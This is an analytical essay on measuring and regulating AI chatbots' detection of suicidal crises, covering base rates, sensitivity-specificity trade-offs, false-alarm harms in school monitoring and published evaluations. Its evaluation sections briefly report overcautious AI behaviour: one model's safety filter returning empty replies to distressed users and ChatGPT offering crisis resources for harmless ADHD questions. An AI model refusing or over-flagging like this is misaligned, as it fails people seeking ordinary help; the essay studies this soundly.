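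The detector's error rates would probably differ between the two services, though. Most people who ask a general assistant for recipes or computer code write nothing that a detector could mistake for a crisis, whereas users of a therapy app write about grief, self-loathing and past suicide attempts. Suppose a detector never errs on unemotional conversations but wrongly flags 2% of emotional ones that contain no crisis. Its specificity is about 99.9% on a general assistant where 5% of conversations are emotional, and 98% on a therapy app where all of them are. With 90% sensitivity, about 57% of its flags on the assistant are correct, against 31% on the therapy app, so the ranking in the table reverses. A regulator therefore can't use Bayes' rule alone to adjust a figure from one service to another, and has to measure the detector again on the second service.

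Base rates can be much higher among particular groups of users. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people who use AI for emotional support, 51.5% reported suicidal ideation in the previous year. A detector would see a lower rate in practice, because nearly all the participants had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, the figure covers a year rather than a week, and people who have suicidal thoughts don't necessarily tell a chatbot. But the survey suggests that a service built for emotional support should not assume OpenAI's 0.15% applies to its own users.

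Published test scores are also misleading when applied to ordinary traffic. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. The figure appears to come from OpenAI's 91% score on deliberately difficult test cases, and that score measured compliance with all of the company's desired behaviour.

### Messages, conversations and users

To see how much the unit of counting matters, suppose a million users of one service each have five ten-message conversations in a week. Of these users, 1,500 are in crisis, and each expresses it in three messages of one conversation. The detector reads each message separately, catches 60% of crisis messages and has a specificity of 99.9%. A conversation or user counts as flagged if at least one message is flagged, and the detector's errors are independent.

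| Unit | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.009% | 60% | 99.9% | 5% |
| Conversation | 0.03% | 94% | 99.0% | 3% |
| User | 0.15% | 94% | 95.1% | 3% |

With three chances to detect each person in crisis, the detector's sensitivity rises from 60% to 94%. But it also has 50 chances to wrongly flag each user who is not in crisis, so almost 5% of those users receive at least one false flag. Counting by user instead of by message would therefore let the detector meet a 90% sensitivity target that it would otherwise miss, but make it miss a 99% specificity target that it would otherwise meet. Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates both effects, because a detector that misreads someone's way of writing once is likely to misread it again.

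In real chat logs, counts by user and by message can differ widely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that many of its participants discussed an intent to harm themselves or others, yet the researchers found only 69 messages that expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. For a duty to refer people to help, it makes more sense to count users or conversations than messages, because someone who has expressed a suicidal thought three times doesn't necessarily need three hotline notices.

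### What suicide research found

Rosen, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen applied similar reasoning to psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone. For a rare outcome, that means beating a clinician who always predicts that it won't happen. Meehl and Rosen complained that the literature almost never reported base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests met this standard.

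Accuracy counts every error equally. When crises are rare enough, a chatbot operator judging by accuracy alone should prefer a system that never flags anyone to a detector that catches 90% of crises with 99% specificity. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must consider a missed crisis worse than a false alarm and decide how much worse.

Better data did not solve the problem. Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) reports a study of 4,800 patients admitted consecutively to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital. Researchers assessed the patients on a wide range of measures, including most of those that earlier work had linked to suicide, and then recorded who later attempted suicide or died by it. Many items correlated with later suicides and attempts, but no single item, score or statistical combination could identify which patients would attempt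 suicide or die by it. Every method missed many cases and produced far too many false positives to be workable.

Belsher and colleagues' *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies with 64 prediction models and more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but when they predicted a death by suicide, most were right no more than 1% of the time. This is because suicide is rare. If one person in 1,000 will die by suicide, a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity will be right about only 0.4% of the people it flags. HCPLive reported that the researchers advised clinicians to decide what positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged) they would accept before testing a new model. Lawmakers could do the same before setting an accuracy target.

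### Which lessons apply to chatbots

The arithmetic of rare events applies to detecting crises as much as to predicting suicide, and so does the advice to report base rates and distrust overall accuracy. The pessimism about how good the tools can get applies less readily. The psychiatrist George E. Murphy argued that predicting suicide inevitably produces many false positives because suicide is rare and has no unique predictor. Only the first reason applies when a chatbot looks for a thought that the user has expressed. The evidence is in the conversation, even if it is sometimes vague or disguised, whereas a person's future also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

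A crisis flag can be correct even if the user never attempts suicide. The finding that most prediction models are right at most 1% of the time is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot can identify when to show a hotline number.

Murphy also observed that prevention "generates no data". If a hospital identifies a patient as high risk and treatment prevents a suicide, the prediction looks wrong in the records. A crisis detector doesn't have this problem, because successful help doesn't change what the user wrote. A numeric target therefore suits detection better than prediction.

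The older research applies directly when a law or company policy depends on what the user will do next, as with the "credible and imminent threat" in California's Adam's Law or Meta's planned alerts to emergency services. If, purely for illustration, one in 100 of the people in crisis among the million weekly users would attempt suicide within days, about 14 of the 11,335 flagged users would do so. About 12% of the flags would be right about what users had expressed, but only about 0.1% would correctly predict an attempt. Human reviewers could clear most of the 9,985 users who were not in crisis by reading their conversations. They would still have to predict which 14 of the other 1,350 would attempt suicide, and Pokorny's researchers could not make that kind of prediction.

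## How many false alarms is one more detected crisis worth?

An operator can catch more crises by lowering its detector's threshold, but each additional crisis it catches brings more false alarms than the one before. A legal target for sensitivity therefore also determines how many people the system wrongly flags.

### The price of a higher sensitivity

Suppose a detector gives every user a score each week. The scores of users who are not in crisis follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The scores of users in crisis follow a second normal curve of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups completely.

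The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. A very strict threshold puts this detector in the bottom left corner, where it flags almost nobody. As the operator lowers the threshold, the detector moves up and to the right, steeply at first and then more gradually. The area under the curve is about 0.98. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains that this area is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen real crisis higher than a randomly chosen non-crisis. Guessing would give 0.5.

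The table shows how the detector would perform on a service with a million weekly users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) are in crisis.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Crises caught | False alarms | False alarms for one more crisis caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5% | 1,200 | 15,400 | 90 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 1,350 | 42,800 | 350 |
| 95% | 8.8% | 1,425 | 87,600 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 25% | 1,485 | 249,900 | 7,900 |

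The last column rises more steeply than the average. At 99% sensitivity, the detector raises an average of about 170 false alarms for every crisis it catches, which some people might accept, but catching each of the last few crises adds about 7,900 false alarms.

If a law fixes sensitivity alone, an operator running at 90% can meet a 99% target by changing one setting. Its false alarms rise almost sixfold, but the detector gets no better at telling the two groups apart. To reach 95% sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the operator would have to separate the two curves by almost four standard deviations, which takes a better model or better training data. The detector in the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would already need a gap of 3.6. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, so the figures would differ, but the trade-off would remain.

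Swets and colleagues describe the same choice in breast cancer screening. If radiologists act whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might find 95 and alarm 50. The radiologists are equally skilled in both cases, so their skill doesn't determine which threshold they should use.

### The rule for choosing a threshold

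Decision theory supplies a rule, provided that someone can say how bad each kind of error is. Call the harm of a false alarm C_FP and the harm of a miss C_FN, and let p be the probability that a particular user is in crisis. Flagging the user carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging carries p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when the first amount is smaller, which happens when

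p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that only the ratio of the two harms matters, so it is enough to decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed crisis. If the answer is nine, the operator should flag anyone whose probability of being in crisis is above 10%, even though many of those flags will be wrong. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost the bank much more than refusing a legitimate one.

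For the detector as a whole, the operator should keep lowering the threshold until one more crisis costs as many false alarms as a miss is worth. On the ROC curve, the best operating point is where the slope equals

(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × C_FP ÷ C_FN

The National Academies derive the same condition by minimising the total burden of misses and false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 0.15%, the slope is about 0.67, and the illustrative detector should run at about 95% sensitivity.

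The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a sensitivity target implies. A law that requires 99% sensitivity from this detector implies that one miss is as bad as 7,900 false alarms, whether or not any legislator believes that. The implied ratio changes with the technology, so a fixed target doesn't express a fixed judgement about the two errors. If the two curves were four standard deviations apart, a 95% target would imply that a miss is about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 1,000 times with this detector.

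Even when a life may be at stake, the harm of a miss (C_FN) is only the good that the response would have done, and no response prevents every death. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) note in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the threshold should fall as a treatment becomes more effective. If few people who see a hotline number call it, failing to show it does less harm than the seriousness of the crisis suggests. Choosing a threshold therefore requires evidence about the response as well as the detector.

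### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned this reasoning into a single score. Net benefit adds up the real cases that a test finds and subtracts the false alarms, after discounting each false alarm by how little it matters compared with a miss:

Net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

The next table applies it to the illustrative detector. The ratios in the second column are invented, and another person might choose very different ones. The scores are per million users.

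| Response | One miss is as bad as | Act above a probability of | Score at 95% sensitivity | Best sensitivity | Score at best sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline message | 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 1,340 | 95% | 1,340 |
| Paused conversation | 100 false alarms | 1% | 550 | 81% | 1,050 |
| Alert to a parent | 10 false alarms | 9% | −7,330 | 54% | 620 |

A score of 1,340 means the detector does as much good as one that catches 1,340 crises and raises no false alarms. When the detector is set to catch 95% of crises, it is very useful for showing hotline messages, but using it to alert parents is worse than sending no alerts. At a stricter threshold, it catches only 54% of crises but becomes worth using for parent alerts.

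Net benefit can also be used to compare the detector with showing every user the same message. With the ratio of 1,000 in the table, showing everyone the hotline message scores 500, well below the detector. If the message is so unobtrusive that the ratio is 10,000, showing it to everyone scores 1,400 and the detector scores at most 1,460. Detection therefore adds little when the response is as mild as a permanent helpline link, unless a well-timed message helps much more than a link users have learned to overlook.

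In Pokorny's 1983 study of psychiatric patients, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong, and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients rated as low risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large conclude in *Pokorny's complaint* (2017) that mental health services should work out an adequate standard of care and try to give it to every patient, instead of directing help based on predicted risk.

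### How accurate is accurate enough?

That argument is weaker for help that is worth giving to some people but too expensive to give to all. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how well a model must predict suicide attempts before American doctors should use it. They simulated adult patients over their lifetimes and offered one of two programmes to those the model marked as high risk. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which costs $96 a year and lowers the risk of an attempt by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs $1,088 and lowers it by 53%. They counted a programme as cost-effective if the health system paid no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

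At 95% specificity, the model needed a sensitivity of 17% to justify the phone calls and 36% to justify the therapy. The required positive predictive values, the share of flagged patients who go on to attempt suicide, were only 0.8% and 1.7%. Either programme would still be worth its cost if more than 98 in 100 flags were wrong. Ross and colleagues note that doctors already offer blood thinners to some heart patients whose annual risk of a stroke is around 1%.

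Halving the population's risk of suicide attempts raised the required sensitivity for the phone calls to 34%, and doubling it lowered the requirement to 8%, but the required predictive value stayed at about 0.8%. This fits the decision rule, whose threshold depends on costs and not on the base rate. A legal minimum for predictive value would therefore suit different services better than a minimum for sensitivity. A general assistant would have to flag more sparingly than a therapy app to meet it, as the rule recommends. But an operator could also meet it by flagging only the most obvious cases.

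The answer also depended heavily on how much society will pay for a year of healthy life. When Ross and colleagues lowered that limit from $150,000 to $50,000, the sensitivity required for the phone calls to be cost-effective rose from 17% to 57%, although the medical evidence was the same.

These results can't justify every response to a weak flag. In the simulation, a false alarm takes an hour of the patient's time and leads to a short appointment costing $76 and an offer of help that the patient may refuse. Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma because they had no primary care data on them. They also warn that most evidence for the two programmes comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, and they call for pilot studies before any large-scale use. The study supports a low threshold for offering cheap, voluntary help, but not for sending the police, which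 is neither cheap nor voluntary.

### What a false alarm does to the person flagged

Some of the best evidence comes from American schools, where software has scanned students' writing for years. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study of alerts from the monitoring company Bark, reports that the company's free school tools were used in more than 2,600 districts with over five million children. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because schools also look for violence, bullying and nudity, and their students usually can't switch to another service.

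The mildest outcome of a false alarm is a needless hotline message. At 95% sensitivity, the illustrative detector would show four or five of these a year to the average user who is not in crisis. In practice, a few people, such as novelists and nurses, would see them constantly, and most would never see one. The main risk is probably that users learn to dismiss the messages. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) warns of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who receive too many false positives, and the same could happen to users, including those who later need the number.

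A service can reduce the harm from false alarms by asking users whether it understood them correctly. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for school students, does this when a message sets off its detector, telling the student that it is concerned about serious harm. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, a student who confirms the concern chooses from a list of what is happening. If the problem is severe, the chatbot asks about its seriousness, gives a hotline number and helps write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff. If the student says the chatbot misunderstood, a member of the clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. Most false alarms would therefore end for the student after one question, though a stranger would still read the conversation.

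An automatic interruption is harder to correct. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a photography class in Lawrence, Kansas, whose students had to see the principal after the monitoring program Gaggle flagged their work for nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, and some students could prove the mistake only because they had kept copies elsewhere. The equivalent for a chatbot user is losing a conversation partway through, which would matter most to people using it for support.

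Lawrence also provides a rare count of false alarms. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". Gaggle's employees normally check flagged material before the company alerts a school, according to The Seattle Times and AP's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. If they did so in Lawrence, the school still received roughly two false alarms for every real concern after human review. The count doesn't show how many students in trouble the software missed.

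The district's officials defend the system, saying it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They also changed its settings to reduce false alerts. That may have been sensible, but the district couldn't know how many real threats the new settings missed unless someone checked.

A correct alert to a parent can do real good. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told The Seattle Times and AP that families often don't know their child is struggling. The counsellor received three or four alerts a month, and the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. A false alert exposes a child's private writing to a parent for no benefit, and an apology can't undo that. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is the source of the distress.

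The most serious harms come from police and hospital involvement. Lurye found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law permits these when a person poses a danger to themselves or others. Some of the 72 may have saved a life, and the figures don't show how many were necessary. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, says that a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful. Meta's count of emergency referrals from Facebook and Instagram also doesn't show how many of the people referred were in danger.

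A law can make false alarms more harmful by requiring a particular response. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. In 2023, police there arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle picked up an offensive joke she had made to friends about killing people. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. The case concerned violence rather than self-harm, but it shows how much the harm from a false alarm depends on the discretion of the people who receive it.

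### The people the system never flags

Monitoring also reduces privacy for users whom the system never flags, because it must scan everyone's conversations. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025 over what their complaint calls "drag-net searches". Scanning also produces sensitive information that someone has to store. Reporters investigating Gaggle accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents through a records request. According to Newsday, anyone with the link could read the files without a password.

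Changing the threshold does not reduce the harm of scanning people's chats. To account for this harm, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would be willing to test to find a single real case if the test never made a mistake. One divided by that number is the "test harm", which they subtract from net benefit. Someone willing to have software scan 10,000 people's chats to find one person in crisis would subtract 100 per million people from the scores in the table above, and the hotline message would still be well worth showing. Someone willing to scan no more than 500 would subtract 2,000. At a base rate of 0.15%, even a perfect detector scores only 1,500 before that subtraction, so that person should oppose monitoring however accurate the detector is.

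People may also respond to monitoring by saying less. The counsellor in Vancouver said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged." That is one person's observation, and chatbot users may not avoid detection at the same rate. But the effect could matter more than a few points of sensitivity. If 1,500 people would normally mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and fear of an alert silences a fifth of them, a detector with 95% sensitivity catches 1,140 of the remaining 1,200, while a detector with 80% sensitivity that deters nobody catches 1,200 of the full 1,500. A regulator's test would still rate the first detector higher, because people who say nothing don't appear in the test data.

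Research summarised in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* suggests that most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring students online, while students have mixed views. Consent seems to make monitoring more acceptable. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members wanted to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who directs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would name a contact when a chatbot suggested it. She said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

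Detectors may also get worse if people refuse to let developers use their data. Hanson points to Vermont's H 814, which lets people revoke permission to use their sensitive data. If those who rely on chatbots for mental health support are the most likely to refuse, developers will have the least data on the people they most need to recognise.

### Do some groups draw more false alarms?

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of users. Suppose people who write in a certain dialect use more dramatic expressions, so their ordinary conversations score half a standard deviation higher on the illustrative detector. With the same threshold, their false-alarm rate is 11%, compared with 4.3% for everyone else. If another group expresses distress more indirectly and its crisis conversations score half a standard deviation lower, the detector catches 78% of its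 crises instead of 90%. If both groups are small, the overall rates will hardly change, and an operator could meet a numeric target without noticing either problem.

There is little direct evidence on chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from models that predict suicide from health records. A study by R. Yates Coley and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), used records of outpatient visits to mental health specialists and suggested that such models may be less accurate for Black patients and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. One likely reason is that people with worse access to health care have sparser records. A chatbot detector reads what the user writes, so it wouldn't have that flaw, but it could have others if its developers trained it mostly on one group's way of writing.

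Language is the most obvious candidate for separate reporting. Bark's school tools evaluate content in English and Spanish, so a student who writes to a friend in Vietnamese may get little protection from them. Chatbots support many more languages. A law could require operators to report sensitivity and false-alarm rates for each major language, but operators would need clinicians who could judge conversations in each one.

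### Who would read the flags?

Human review is the usual remedy for false alarms, but a large service would need thousands of reviewers. Suppose a service has 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did in October 2025, 0.15% of them are in crisis, and the detector has 90% sensitivity. If each flag takes five minutes to review and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the service would need about 18,900 full-time reviewers at 99% specificity and about 3,900 at 99.9%.

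OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. The table gives the updated burden, assuming the same base rate.

| Specificity | Real flags per week | False flags per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
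| 99% | 1.6 million | 12 million | 28,300 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 5,900 |
| 100% | 1.6 million | 0 | 3,400 |

Even a detector that never raised a false alarm would need 3,400 reviewers, without allowing for holidays, training, night shifts or the strain of the work. The detector with curves three standard deviations apart would need about 110,000 at 90% sensitivity. At 99% specificity, reviewers would also read the private conversations of 12 million people a week who were not in crisis, so human review would reduce one harm of false alarms but add to the loss of privacy.

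No company is likely to hire on that scale. A team of 100 could check 48,000 flags a week, equal to about 3% of the correct flags in the table. An operator with a team that size would have to send it only the highest-scoring conversations, or only those of users who have signed up for alerts. The threshold for human review would then depend far more on the number of reviewers than on the relative harm of false alarms and missed crises.

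A legal requirement that people review every flag would make this worse. The cheapest way to comply would be to raise the threshold for flagging until the existing staff could review every flag, but then fewer users in less obvious distress would see helpline numbers. Lawmakers could avoid that by requiring human review only before the provider contacts someone outside the chat, and letting software show helpline numbers without review.

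### Who should choose the threshold?

A hotline message and a police call need different thresholds. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless message, the operator should show the message to anyone with at least a 0.1% chance of being in crisis. If failing to send the police to someone in immediate danger is ten times as bad as sending them needlessly, the operator should call only when the chance of immediate danger exceeds 9%. That threshold is more than 70 times the rate in the previous section's illustration, where about 0.1% of flagged users attempted suicide within days.

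Swets and colleagues suggested that a decision-maker with several possible actions might set two or three thresholds on the same scale. The operator could show helplines at a low score, ask the user a question at a higher score and send the conversation to a reviewer at a third, higher score. A law with one accuracy figure for "crisis detection" would have to apply that figure to all three responses or specify which one it covered.

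Statisticians can calculate the best threshold once they have the ratio of the harm from a missed crisis to the harm from a false alarm, but they can't derive that ratio from data alone. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls it "typically subjective" and says it is likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. A doctor can discuss it with the patient. A chatbot operator could similarly let adults choose how readily the service alerts a contact, but it must still set a default for those who don't choose.

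Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that health care institutions trade misses against false alarms whether they know it or not, and that they are often unable or unwilling to state the ratio they use. Chatbot operators have the same problem, with added commercial and legal pressures. An operator will flag too many people if it fears lawsuits over missed crises, and too few if it fears losing customers annoyed by false alarms.

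A legislature could set the acceptable number of false alarms per additional detected crisis, hand the decision to a health regulator that consults people who have been suicidal, or leave it to operators and make them publish their choice. Elected officials would at least have to defend their decision. Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, defended the district's monitoring at a public meeting in July 2024, saying "you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Under California's SB 243, an operator can make the same trade for millions of people without disclosing how many false alarms it accepts for each additional crisis it detects.

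## How well do current systems detect crises, and could a regulator check?

Whoever sets a numeric target needs to know how well current systems work, and a regulator enforcing it would have to measure their performance. Companies with a product to sell produced much of the published evidence. Some studies count the crises that software flags, while others grade the chatbot's replies.

### The Ash audit

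The audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, comes closest to testing detection on real users. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. In the main part of the audit, clinicians read only the conversations that the researchers' own language model flagged but Ash's classifier did not.

The auditing model flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had also caught 456 of them, so those users had already seen a banner with crisis resources. The other 344 included the 80 confirmed crises that the classifier had missed. In three of those 80, the conversational model gave no crisis resources either. All three involved self-injury, and a numeric target would count each as one miss, though they differ in seriousness. In one, the user's meaning was ambiguous. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but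 gave no hotline. In the third, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

The classifier's sensitivity can't be calculated from these counts, because clinicians never checked how many of the 456 were real crises. If all of them were, the classifier caught 456 of 536, or 85%, and if half were, it caught 74%. In a separate random sample, clinicians found a crisis in six of 600 conversations, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. Missing 80 of 200 would mean a sensitivity of about 60%, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on six cases. The classifier would fail a legal floor of 90% on any of these figures, but Ash as a whole would probably pass.

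A target has to specify whether failures are counted as a share of all conversations or only of those involving a crisis. In the random sample, all six users in crisis received resources, and Stamatis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. But because only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a crisis, failing in 0.5% of all conversations could mean failing half of the people in crisis. Among users in crisis, the 95% interval for the share who receive resources runs from 54% to 100%.

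Users who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, also keeps the transcripts private to protect users, so nobody outside the company can recheck the clinicians' labels.

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A system can notice a crisis and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested the replies of 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also took a language model's draft list of things a good reply should do, rewrote most of it, and weighted each item by importance. Three AI graders then decided by majority vote which items each reply satisfied.

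The best AI model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%. Reference answers that the clinicians had prepared scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the criteria while editing the answers. The median model did better at avoiding harmful content (94.5% of the criteria) and recognising the crisis (82.5%) than at directing the user to help (70.3%) and calming the situation (46.0%).

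In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for connecting the user with help. A detection target would count all of these as successes. The gap is less alarming given what the researchers found when they examined 200 of these conversations: 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% never offered a route to help. Most of the replies were incomplete or generic, and would probably satisfy a law like California's SB 243, which requires only a referral.

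The best score on the recognition criteria was 93.3%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model overall, scored 20.2%. These scores don't quite measure sensitivity, because a reply could lose marks for failing to acknowledge the distress openly. Another model's safety filter returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that rewards refusals would have counted those replies as passes. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide.

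VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, also finds weaknesses in how chatbots respond after detecting a risk. It rates whether a chatbot detects a risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of AI. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* validates the test's AI graders against clinicians. In that study, one grader marked half of the simulated conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never asked directly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The three chatbots tested (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) are now old, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current performance.

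### Long conversations and indirect language

People often reveal a crisis gradually. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer from the digital health company Sword Health. The layer analyzes each message together with all the earlier ones. A small classifier flags possible risks, and a slower reasoning model checks them. If the reasoning model confirms a risk, the layer gives the chatbot instructions for responding.

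Psychologists labelled the risks in 400 synthetic conversations that used the layer. The layer caught 92% of the conversations with a risk of self-harm or harm to others, with a specificity of 85%, but only 57% of the individual messages with such a risk. The false alarms in the conversation count concerned harm to others. For self-harm alone, the layer caught 91% of the conversations, with a specificity of 100%.

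Much of that difference comes from timing. In the risky conversations, the layer raised its first alarm at the same message as the psychologists 55% of the time, and two or more messages late 21% of the time. The psychologists didn't always agree with each other either. When at least two saw a risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message 61% of the time. A regulator could therefore check whether a system notices a crisis at some point in a conversation much more reliably than whether it notices immediately, but a late response can't help someone who has already left the conversation.

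Detection systems can also miss risk that is expressed indirectly. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected excerpts from Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide. In 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts, the only warning signs were implicit, such as metaphors, slang or sound-alike words. A list of explicit terms would miss all of these. It would also flag a user who mentioned suicide after losing a game, though experts judged that user to be at low risk after reading a friend's reply.

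Yet context helped the AI models less than such examples suggest. When Wang and colleagues removed everything except the suspicious message, GPT-5's F1 score fell from 72.0 to 69.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76.4 to 73.4. F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over six levels of risk. The groups are made up of people talking to each other about suicide, so the proportions may be quite different on a chatbot.

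DistressBench offers some evidence that vague distress no longer gives models particular trouble. Models scored 71.6% on conversations with vague distress and 70.7% on those with explicit intent to cause harm. They scored lower in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), but Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the models performed worse as conversations went on or the longer cases were harder.

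### Testing parental alerts from outside

Outsiders can test a finished product without the company's help. In autumn 2026, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts this way. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, says that testers sent 450 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating.

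The testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of history rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputes this, saying that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls became active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, which can take several hours, and has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The institute replied that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and still produced no alerts.

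Two alerts in 450 prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. All the prompts came from one account, and a parent who has just received an alert about suicide may not need another for every later message. The psychiatrists also judged which prompts called for a crisis resource, which is a lower threshold than alerting a parent. The new accounts provide a better test. If 13 properly linked accounts produced no alerts, the true alert rate for such conversations is probably below 21%. But the institute doesn't report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, and if only five had, the rate could be as high as 45%.

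The same report uses a numeric target, which is rare. In its most serious categories, the institute expects a product to offer some resource for at least 95% of the prompts that warrant one. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT did so for 88%, both before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026, but the share of these replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. A regulator that checked only whether ChatGPT offered some resource would have missed that decline. The target also doesn't measure false alarms. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the prompts warranted them.

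The Youth AI Safety Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. According to its funding disclosure, it takes money from philanthropists and industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but keeps editorial control.

### How many crises would a regulator need to see?

Suppose a regulator wants to show that a system catches at least 95% of crises. It collects a number of real crises, n, and the system catches all of them. If the true sensitivity were only 95%, the chance of such a perfect run would be 0.95ⁿ. The regulator can rule out luck with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5% or less:

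0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

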